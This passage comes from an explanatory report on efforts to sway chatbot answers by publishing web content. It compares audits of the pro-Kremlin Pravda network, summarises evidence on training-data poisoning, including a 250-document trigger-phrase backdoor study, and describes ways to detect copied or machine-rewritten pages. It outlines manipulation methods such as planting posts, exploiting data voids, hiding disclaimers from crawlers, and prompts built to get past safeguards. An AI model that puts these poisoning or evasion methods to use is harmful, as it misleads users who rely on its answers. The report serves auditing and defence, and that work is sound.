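Adding posts to the same gadget over time would keep differences between gadgets from affecting the comparison. Liu and colleagues decided against this because the number of posts would rise along with the time available for indexing. An auditor can solve that problem with a control group, keeping a randomly chosen half of the gadgets at one post throughout and comparing how much the citation rate grew in each group.

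To test quantity against quality, which neither version does, the auditor could publish one detailed article with test results about each gadget and ten thin articles that contradict it, with different markers for each side. The auditor should also randomly assign which side makes which claim, in case one claim is more plausible. The auditor would then control the competing material without misrepresenting a real product.

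An auditor can learn much about the effect of volume only from services that cite planted posts. DeepSeek cited none in the main experiment or the ten-topic one. In October it announced the filter against GEO manipulation that 寻空 discussed. If an auditor now repeats the experiments on DeepSeek and again finds no citations of planted posts, that result can't be attributed to the new filter.

### Other live tests

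Makosiewicz's second round of questions is a rough version of that contest between sources. It came after an official list of denials appeared on the paperweight company's website and three false stories that contradicted one another appeared elsewhere. Gemini and Perplexity then repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers, while the two ChatGPT models did so in under 7% and cited the official denials in 84%.

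The most successful story was an article written to look like an investigation. It debunked some of the other false claims, then introduced new ones, which five of the eight products repeated. Each of the three stories appeared only once, so repetition can't explain why this one did best. Its detail and apparent credibility are more likely reasons. The results are only suggestive, because the false stories and the denials were published at the same time and many of the questions contained false assumptions. Makosiewicz also works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for monitoring brands.

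*I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes a test that began in March 2026 with a new site of machine-written statistics, which had a page for each combination of 300 topics and 200 countries. In the first 12 hours, the site received over 29,000 requests from GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to gather training data. During a three-hour sample, GPTBot made over 5,200 requests and OpenAI's search crawler made 94. These requests are not evidence that any answer used the pages.

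In an October follow-up, *Publish stats, get cited*, Yesilyurt (2026) reported that there were 50,000 invented statistics and that ChatGPT had sent the site more than 10,000 visits in seven months, although Google had dropped its pages. KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026) adds that Google had indexed nearly everything within a week, before two updates cut the site's visibility. Over 30 days, ChatGPT fetched pages from the site about 72,000 times in response to users.

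This site began with no standing, like the self-hosted site in the Fudan test, yet ChatGPT used it heavily. The two results don't conflict, because this site had far more pages and far more time. By KIberblick's count it had grown to about 65,000 pages, so the average was little more than one fetch per page in those 30 days. If the fetches were spread widely, the pages succeeded because each answered a narrow question with little competition, such as one about marketing budgets in a particular country, and not because they filled a single result list. The test didn't include a smaller site for comparison, so the effect of the number of pages is unknown. Yesilyurt also works for Peec AI, which sells GEO services.

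### Testing in public

Yesilyurt's invented statistics also ended up in an academic paper and a bank's investment research. The home page carried a notice that AI had written the site, but Yesilyurt hid the notice from crawlers so that they would not discount the content. People who saw the figures in a ChatGPT answer were therefore unlikely to see the warning. People will look up and use plausible statistics about real countries, unlike a fuel-tank protocol named after a cactus.

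Liu and colleagues took more precautions. They excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and material aimed at vulnerable people. They deleted their posts within four weeks of the end of each phase, then asked the services about the topics again. They also reported their findings to all ten companies, six of which acknowledged the report.

Even so, their travel articles were about real places. The team had ruled out safety and medical claims in these articles, but the markers included pollution above a health threshold and a risk from toxic gas. Invented places would have avoided this problem. A BBC journalist limited the risk by making the false claim about himself. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that he got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a champion hot-dog eater.

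Deletion is only a partial remedy because search services keep copies of the pages and a training crawler may already have collected them. At the rate GPTBot visited Yesilyurt's site, it could have fetched all 27 Fudan posts in under a minute. An auditor should therefore publish as few pages as the test needs, and include only claims that would do no harm if a future model repeated them.

Some questions can be studied without publishing false pages. Landymore also reports on a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands and checked the shops they suggested. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. An audit like this measures what shoppers already encounter, but it can't establish whether the number of scam pages caused the result.

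An auditor can also run the test on a private copy of the search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) saved real results for 44 tasks, had a model write 528 misleading sources, and tested them only in a closed environment. With this method, the auditor can control how many misleading pages the model receives without exposing the public to them. But it leaves out the live index and ranker, so the auditor would still need a small public test to find out whether the live service would retrieve such pages.

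## Judge a claim that a campaign has changed chatbots' answers

When an auditor plants an invented claim and a chatbot repeats it, the planted pages must be the source. Real campaigns are harder to judge because other people usually publish the same claims. The most studied example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Since early 2025, several teams have tested whether this network or other Russian propaganda affects chatbots' answers, and their headline results range from 5% to 71%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the teams asked and counted.

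NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites copy from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and produce no original reporting. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified the network in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it.

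### Where the 3.6 million articles come from

"LLM grooming" means publishing large amounts of material so that language models will absorb or retrieve it and repeat its claims. The term comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, a February 2025 report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from the same report.

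The figure of 3.6 million articles a year is an estimate from a small sample. The researchers picked ten of the network's 97 distinct sites at random, counted the articles each published in 48 hours, and scaled the average of 213.4 per site up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the sample's articles, so the standard error is about half the estimate. The true figure could well be higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

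The count dates from January and February 2025, after the network had expanded, but NewsGuard gives 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, and others have repeated this. Many of the articles are copies of one another, since the network can automatically translate an article and post it on dozens of its sites. Not every article contains a false claim. Of 100 articles that the US-focused site published on 30 January 2025, 20 were about an air accident in Washington. NewsGuard identified 207 false claims across the network.

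In this report, the American Sunlight Project inferred the network's purpose from its sites, which have no search function, poor layouts and almost no readers. It did not test any chatbot or search any training data. The US-focused site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. The project reasoned that if the sites aren't for people, they are probably for machines. But a contractor paid by the article would also have little reason to fix the layout. The project also proposes two other motives, both aimed at human readers, and presents all three as compatible.

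The report also treats the network's timing as evidence, dating its creation to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. But a footnote in the report puts the founding in early 2022, and NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022. The network may therefore be older than ChatGPT, although its operators could have adopted a new purpose later.

NewsGuard also cites a speech by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The speech is good evidence that some propagandists have thought of influencing AI this way, but NewsGuard does not report that Dougan has any role in running the Pravda sites.

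### What NewsGuard's 33% measures

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published its test in March 2025. It gave ten chatbots three prompts about each of 15 false claims that the network had spread. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt was worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" prompt was designed to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim (33.6%), 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

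The test is good evidence that chatbots retrieved Pravda pages. They linked directly to the network's false stories in 56 answers and cited 92 different articles in all. One chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. No developer could have trained and released a model on that article in time, so the chatbot must have found it by searching. NewsGuard wrote of "retrieved data", but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data, a different claim that NewsGuard had not tested.

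It is much weaker evidence that the network changed what the chatbots answered. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim did not link to a false Pravda story. Some of those answers came from two chatbots that never cite sources, but the network only republishes claims, so they were also available elsewhere. NewsGuard points out that a chatbot that blocked every Pravda site could still pick up the same claims from the original source. Many of the 151 answers might therefore have been the same without the network.

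The 33% is also a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. Two thirds of the prompts were leading or malign, and NewsGuard gave no separate result for the neutral ones. The rate for neutral prompts was above zero, since four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim when asked "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was launching a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations.

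More evidence of the network's reach came the same month from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish firm CheckFirst. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, though nearly four fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions and only 133 in the English one. The researchers also tried four chatbots, and none warned users about the network. They called this a "simple test" and didn't give the number of prompts or answers, so readers can't calculate a rate.

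### Comparing the audits

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in October 2025, reports a far lower figure than NewsGuard's from similar questions. On 22 April 2025, seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, the university team put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four did both.

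*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), looked at a wider set of Russian sources, including state broadcasters such as RT and sites tied to intelligence agencies. Its questions covered five broad subjects, such as peace talks and Ukrainian refugees.

Three more audits followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos tested claims from a single sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The number of answers comes from InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately chose subjects that the mainstream press had barely covered. By far the largest audit is in Greene and Shapiro's paper in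 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which they summarise in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots or models | Answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from Pravda sites, each asked three ways | 10 | 450 | Claim repeated, even with a caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions about Kremlin claims | 4 | 416 | False claim confirmed | 5.0% |
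| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on the war, in five languages | 4 | 300 | Any Russian state-attributed source cited | 18% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one outlet, in three languages | 5 | About 3,000 | Claim endorsed, or treated as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 2 | 256 | Claim repeated, even if flagged as doubtful | 70% and 71% |
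| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions generated from propaganda and news | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Answer aligned with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

GDI's 70% looks alarming mainly because it includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These rates are still high, but GDI had picked the questions that chatbots were most likely to fail.

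The coding rule explains less of the gap between NewsGuard and the university team. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated a claim "only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues required the chatbot to confirm the claim. In the team's study, thirty answers cited a Pravda site without supporting the claim. Counting all thirty as misinformation would have raised the team's rate from 5% to about 12%. Some answers that cited other sites may also have repeated a claim with a caveat, so the rate under NewsGuard's rule could be higher, but it would have to nearly triple from 12% to reach NewsGuard's 33%.

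The wording of the questions probably matters more. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes a ban that never happened, and six of ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) instead asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the answers cited a Pravda site, according to their study's appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. Maristany de las Casas tested loaded questions more systematically and found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% of answers to ones that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

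Small samples alone can't explain why earlier audits overstated the problem, though Greene and Shapiro give that as the main reason. If NewsGuard's 450 answers were independent, its rate would have a 95% interval of about 29% to 38%. The answers cover only 15 claims, which widens the interval considerably, but probably not enough to reach 10%. A larger audit with the same leading and malign prompts would most likely have produced a similar figure with a smaller margin of error. The main advantage of Greene and Shapiro's 6,000 questions is their variety. Some came from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news about Ukraine, and the chatbots aligned with Kremlin narratives even less often on the ordinary ones. Their audit gives the best available estimate of how often chatbots go wrong on the subject, but it doesn't isolate the Pravda network's contribution.

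### Grooming and data voids

Alyukov and colleagues tried to find out how often chatbots cite Pravda sites and why. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite the sites in response to many kinds of question. If the cause was a data void, where little reliable material exists, the citations would appear only on obscure subjects. They asked 13 questions of three kinds.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
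|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims that the press had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five matching obscure stories on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The pattern fits a data void, but the zero is based on only three questions. If a third of all broad questions led to a Pravda citation, three chosen at random would still produce none about 30% of the time. Nearly all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot, so the result may depend on how Copilot searches.

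ISD's audit supports the same conclusion more strongly. Its questions were about heavily covered subjects, and Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers. The chatbots cited other Russian sources much more often. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question about the war is therefore unlikely to get a Pravda page as a source.

Quantity may still have an effect, because bulk publishing is a good way to fill data voids. A network that copies everything pro-Russian into dozens of languages will sometimes have the only page on a subject. Alyukov and colleagues object that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche stories, which the Pravda network does not do. That is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but indiscriminate publishing can fill data voids by accident.

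A publisher can also create a void by inventing a story. Newspapers don't cover events that never happened, so the story has no competition until someone debunks it. GDI asked about the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it says Russia had not captured. Pro-Kremlin sites reported that Russia had captured it, other media had nothing on it, and Mistral Large replied that Russia had taken control. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, once fringe outlets have repeated a story widely enough, AI systems that search for its particular terms find mostly those outlets.

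Even in a data void, a few pages may be enough to influence chatbots' answers. Demos drew all 50 of its claims from ten articles by one organisation, and all five models cited that organisation favourably. Carl Miller, a co-founder of the Demos research unit, attributes this to technical details that made the organisation look like a genuine human rights group. In ISD's audit, ChatGPT cited an English copy of an RT article, hosted on a little-known Azerbaijani site, in response to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. These cases show that quantity isn't necessary, but it may still have an effect. Extra copies could raise the chance that a search index includes at least one, or replace those that a service blocks. They could also influence answers if a model gives more weight to repeated claims.

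Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues could measure these effects, because each examined a network at a single time and did not vary the number of pages. The Fudan team's controlled posting experiments are more informative about volume, even though they concerned invented gadgets rather than a war.

The university study is also limited as a test of grooming. It defines grooming mainly as an attempt to get material into training data, but a citation shows what a chatbot found by searching. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 cited no Pravda site. Those claims may have come from other websites or from training, or the chatbots may have made them up. The team considers the last explanation unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same questions.

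### How NewsGuard answers its critics

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for mixing answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds to such criticisms without naming the study. It defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or to write propaganda. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but it doesn't justify combining their results with those from neutral prompts in a single percentage. Separate figures for each type of prompt would settle much of the dispute.

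NewsGuard also argues that anyone who repeats its tests later should expect different results, because fact-checks have since appeared and companies have updated their systems. This could explain part of the gap. By late April, NewsGuard's own report had been online for weeks, so a chatbot that searched for the Truth Social story could have found a debunking. However, although NewsGuard says it tests claims in the month they are spreading, the claims in its March audit came from a period going back to April 2022, so fact-checkers had plenty of time to address the oldest ones before the audit.

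There is little disagreement about data voids. NewsGuard lists them among the weaknesses that all chatbots share, and its co-chief executive, Crovitz, has blamed them for the problem in a commentary titled *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The remaining dispute is over how often ordinary users are affected and whether the network's size is the reason.

### Whether the pages end up in training data

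An AI company can block a site from its search results within hours, but a model keeps what it learned in training. The evidence on whether campaigns change answers through training data is separate from the audits, and there is much less of it.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to how the site lists its pages for crawlers, which makes them easy to collect.

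Even 40,000 archived Pravda pages would make up only 0.002% of the roughly two billion pages Common Crawl collects in a month. On an obscure subject, they might still be most of what exists, just as a few planted texts can fill a result list drawn from millions of documents. But before training, developers also filter the archive and deduplicate it, which is meant to remove near-identical copies.

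DFRLab tested whether a model had absorbed such material by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. This could not work for the Pravda network, which published most of its pages after the model's training data ends in December 2023, so DFRLab tried other propaganda. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the content that DFRLab tried from it.

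The number of pages on a site was therefore a poor predictor of what the model had memorised. Repeated copies of one text may matter more, or Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger site. Volume can also fail for a more mundane reason. DFRLab's study of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, found that many of the network's pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive stores those pages without their text.

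A model that can recite RT's story may still answer that the claim is false, and may even have learned to label it as propaganda. DFRLab tested whether models could recall the text, not whether they would present its claims as true. Those tests don't justify its confidence that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

The figure people quote most often in this debate is 250 documents. It comes from a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. DFRLab cites the study as evidence that very little material can compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. In the main experiment, models learned from the planted documents to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The phrase had no other meaning, so the models did not learn a different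 response to it from the rest of their training data.

Beliefs about the news are harder to change, because a model is trained on an enormous number of documents about Zelensky and the war, and 250 false ones have to compete with them. The study makes it more plausible that a few hundred pages could teach a model a false association with a name that appears nowhere else, but it doesn't show how many would be needed to change an answer about a well-known event. Llama 3.1 405B is also about thirty times larger than the biggest model in the experiment, so applying even the trigger-phrase result to it requires some extrapolation.

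*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned Russian domains from its training data. They believe they were the first to do this, and they cite the 3.6 million articles and NewsGuard's one-third figure as reasons for the filter. The filter may be sensible even without better evidence, since it takes little effort and removes no original reporting.

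### A checklist for any such claim

These checks apply equally to a government's warning about foreign propaganda and to a GEO firm's boast about its own success.

1. Look for a comparison group. The claim needs answers produced without the campaign's pages, or at least answers from before it began. GDI came closest to providing them. It gave Claude a list of 191 state-linked sites to exclude, which cut the number of matched answers drawing on those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. This suggests that the sites were not decisive, but 34 pairs are too few to be sure. About 150 would be needed to have a good chance of detecting a net shift of ten percentage points.

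2. Find out who chose the questions, and how. An auditor should publish all of them, with separate results for neutral and leading ones. A high failure rate on rare questions can also mean little exposure. If one question in 10,000 concerns a campaign's claims and chatbots get a third of those wrong, they give about 33 bad answers per million questions. Chatbot companies know how often people ask such questions, but outsiders usually don't.

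3. Check that the auditor repeated each question. GDI asked Mistral Large about Volnoye eight times. Some answers found no evidence for the claim, some repeated it with a warning, some repeated it without comment, and some stated it as fact. A single attempt could have supported any headline. Chatbots differ in this respect. In the university study, Gemini's verdicts on the false claims differed between runs in 17% of cases, compared with 3% to 4% for the other three. Repetition doesn't make up for a narrow set of questions, however.

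4. Separate endorsement from mere citation. A chatbot may cite a propaganda site in order to debunk it, or repeat the site's claim without citing anything. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used. The useful figures are the share of answers that state the claim as true, and the share of those that can be traced to the campaign's own pages.

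5. Ask whether anyone tested volume. An auditor could count how many of the network's pages carried each claim, then compare claims that had similar coverage elsewhere. If chatbots endorse a claim on 300 pages no more often than one on three, the extra copies probably add little. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because claims that the network copies most may also be the ones that spread most widely without it. A private corpus avoids this problem, since the auditor can add copies at random and leave everything else alone. Without a test of either kind, the most that an audit can establish is that some of the campaign's pages reached the answers.

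## Find and group copies in the corpus

To count sources instead of pages, an operator must first identify which pages in the corpus are copies of one another. Software can find most near-duplicates efficiently, even among billions of pages. It is much harder to tell paraphrased copies from independent reports that happen to agree.

### Near-duplicates, step by step

*Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data-mining textbook, explains the usual method. It begins by splitting each page into overlapping sequences, called shingles. With three-word shingles, "pull dandelions by hand after heavy rain" becomes "pull dandelions by", "dandelions by hand" and three more. The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together:

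$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If a second page has "light rain" instead of "heavy rain", the two sentences share three of seven distinct shingles, so their similarity is 0.43. One changed word matters less on a longer page. On a 500-word page with five-word shingles, changing one word lowers the similarity only to 0.98.

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow, so a technique called MinHash compresses them. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and the software keeps the smallest for each page. The smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of their distinct shingles, and the two pages have the same minimum only if it comes from a shared one. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each page a signature of 100 numbers, and the fraction of positions where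 two signatures agree estimates the pages' similarity. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives the standard error as $\sqrt{J(1-J)/k}$ for *k* hash functions, which is 0.04 for 100 functions and a similarity of 0.8.

A million pages still make half a trillion pairs, which would take a laptop almost six days at a microsecond each. Banding avoids most of these comparisons. The software cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers (the "rows") and compares two pages only if all the numbers match in at least one band. For a pair with similarity *s*, one band matches with probability $s^r$, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability

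$$P=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

The table shows this probability for the textbook's example and for the settings used by two projects that clean training text for language models, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025).

| Similarity of the pair | 20 bands of 5 (textbook) | 8 bands of 8 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 14 bands of 8 (*Mix, MinHash, and Match*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
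| 0.5 | 47% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 13% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 77% | 92% |

Both projects aimed to remove only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8, but the first set-up misses nearly a quarter of the pairs at exactly 0.8. Finding edited copies requires shorter bands, which also produce more false candidates.

A final check removes the false candidates. The developers of the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) calculated the true Jaccard similarity within each group that MinHash found. They had already deleted exact copies, which takes much less computation and removed 66% of their documents. The near-duplicate step then removed 24% of the remaining 12.7 billion documents. For a corpus that keeps growing, *PUFFER* (2026) describes an index that stores the band values, so new documents can be checked against old ones without starting again.

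### What near-duplicates look like in the news

Metales and colleagues measured copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Using five-word shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.6, they found that 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many of the matching articles.

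The team labelled 150 of the linked pairs, drafting the labels with an AI assistant. In 52 pairs, both articles were the same news-agency story, and in 40 they came from papers with the same owner. Another 22 pairs were syndicated, eight reproduced a press release, and one was an article that another site had republished. Ordinary publishing produces so many near-duplicates that a group of them is weak evidence of a campaign, though an agency story in fifty newspapers is still one source.

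The other 27 pairs were errors, all caused by boilerplate such as login pages and report templates. When the team deleted every line that appeared in at least 20 articles, the share of correct pairs rose from 82% to 97%, but seven correct pairs were lost.

If page A resembles B and B resembles C, software usually puts all three in one group, even if A and C have little in common. This caused few errors in the news sample, where 98% of the articles in groups of three or more closely matched the earliest article in their group.

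### What the method misses

Scattered edits lower the similarity quickly, because each changed word alters up to five shingles. Changing every twentieth word reduces it to about 0.6. Shortening a page also lowers it. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) had people label 27,210 articles from old American newspapers. Genuine reprints had an average similarity of only 0.23 with five-word shingles, because editors had shortened them and scanning had garbled the text.

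Copied text can also go undetected inside a longer page. If a 2,000-word article includes a whole 500-word press release, their similarity is only about 0.25. An operator can find the copy by measuring containment, the share of the shorter text's shingles that also occur in the longer one.

The method fails on paraphrased copies. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency copy, removing the credit and first line and cutting the last 30%. Their detector linked 92% of these to the originals. They then had three language models rewrite the same articles, keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of the 600 rewrites, which typically had a similarity of about 0.05 to the originals. A threshold low enough to catch such pairs would also link many unrelated pages.

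### Finding paraphrased copies

Embeddings, which compare texts by meaning, can find copies more accurately than MinHash if the model is trained on labelled copies. Silcock and colleagues compared groupings of their newspaper articles with human labels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. MinHash scored 73.7, while an embedding model scored 91.5 with that training and 70 without it. The training helped by teaching the model what counts as a copy, since two independent reports of one fire also have similar meanings.

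Even the trained model tended to merge different articles about the same story, articles that shared a quotation, and updated versions of earlier reports. Merging an update with the original can hide a correction.

Metales and colleagues found the same overlap in newer, general-purpose embeddings. Median similarity to the original ranged across models from 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports of the same event and from 0.89 to 0.98 for machine rewrites. With each model's threshold set to flag 5% of a mixed set of comparison articles, the embeddings caught only 46% to 75% of the rewrites.

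The team's own test instead lists the names, dates, amounts and quotations in the later report, and flags it as a copy if fewer than 40% of them are new. A second reporter at a fire usually finds another witness or a new figure, while a rewrite mostly repeats the old ones. The test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It caught 74% when the rewriting model added invented details.

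The names-and-numbers test did much worse on articles written by journalists. It flagged only 11 (17%) of the 63 that were based on the same source as another outlet's article, because journalists usually add material of their own. Plain shingle overlap did better. Given one of these articles and one independent report, it ranked the pair correctly about 90% of the time, compared with just over 60% for the names-and-numbers test. An operator should therefore run both. Neither can detect disagreement, so "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" could end up in the same group.

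Claim-level grouping compares single statements instead of whole pages. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on claim verification, first removed near-identical claims with MinHash, then used embeddings to remove reworded ones. Grouping by claim helps when a long page repeats one planted claim in mostly original text. But independent reports can also make the same claim, so the method shows which pages agree, not whether they got their information separately.

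The instructions in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) treat medical evidence as independent only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of participants. A follow-up report on the same patients doesn't count, even if it appears in a different journal with entirely new wording.

### Ten pages, three sources

Suppose ten pages discuss whether Brackley weed powder, an invented product, is safe for bees. In a press release, the manufacturer says it is. Three news sites reprint the release, and two review sites publish machine-written rewrites. University researchers find in a trial that the powder harms bees, and a newspaper reports on the trial. A beekeepers' association counts its own hives and also finds harm, and a gardening newsletter summarises its findings.

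| Step | What it joins | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 10 |
| MinHash | The press release and three reprints | 7 |
| Names and numbers | The two rewrites, which repeat the release's figures | 5 |
| Reading who credits whom | The newspaper with the trial, the newsletter with the hive count | 3 |

Six of the ten pages call the powder safe, but only one of the three sources does. The last step needs a person or a capable model, because the newspaper and the newsletter wrote their own text and may have added details.

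Grouping by embedding similarity alone might also have merged the trial with the hive count, since both describe bees near treated lawns. That would have left one source on each side and hidden that two separate investigations had found harm.

### Signals beyond the text

People who coordinate without copying each other leave no shared text to find, so investigators have to look at who published the pages, when, and where.

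In Liu and colleagues' $14 purchase, the posts went up almost together, from accounts that had previously covered unrelated businesses. The team therefore suggests several signals that might reveal other campaigns, including tightly timed posts and abrupt changes of topic. They have not tested these signals and describe their detection and false-positive rates as unknown. Close timing can also be innocent, because many newspapers publish an agency story within minutes of each other.

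*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) used the spread of stories to infer links between sites. One cluster contained 338 sites with local-sounding names such as southindynews.com, all registered through one company, Epik. A shared registrar is weak evidence of a common owner because registrars have many customers, but it adds to the evidence from the names and shared stories. The largest cluster contained 885 fairly mainstream sites, including local television stations, so a cluster isn't suspicious in itself.

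Advertising and analytics codes are more direct evidence of ownership. A site that uses Google's services for these purposes carries an account identifier in its code, and two sites with the same identifier usually have the same operator. *Hide and seek in Slovakia* (2021) offers a tool that uses current and past identifiers to map networks of sites. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) also collects identifiers from network traffic and cookies. The method suits content farms that depend on advertising income, because they need an account to get paid. It is less useful against political networks that need no income, and it could wrongly link unrelated sites that use the same web agency.

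*Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020) describes a classifier based on domain registrations, security certificates and hosting. An operator can check these features before a site publishes anything. But the classifier only labels each site as disinformation, real news or other, and sharing a label doesn't establish that two sites belong to the same group.

Metales and colleagues found shared quotations nearly useless for spotting machine rewrites. Ranking pairs by shared quotations alone was right about 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their software required the first 40 characters of a quotation to match exactly, so looser matching might do better. Reporters at the same press conference will also quote the same sentence without copying each other. A shared mistake, such as a misspelled name, should be stronger evidence of a common origin,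 because independent reporters seldom make the same one. The team proposes checking for shared errors, agency credits and common ownership, but has not tested any of these.

Yu and colleagues propose tracing where documents come from and profiling how automated publishers behave, but they did not test these methods either. Until someone measures the error rates, these signals are best used to decide which pages a person should review first.

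### Detectors of machine-written text

An operator could try to avoid this work by deleting all machine-written text. Detectors of such text have improved greatly. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given a simple prompt, each identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram.

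Even with zero errors in 9,687 texts, the true error rate could be 0.03%, or about 300 wrongly flagged pages per million. The figure also excludes other languages. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classed as human, though AI may have written some of them.

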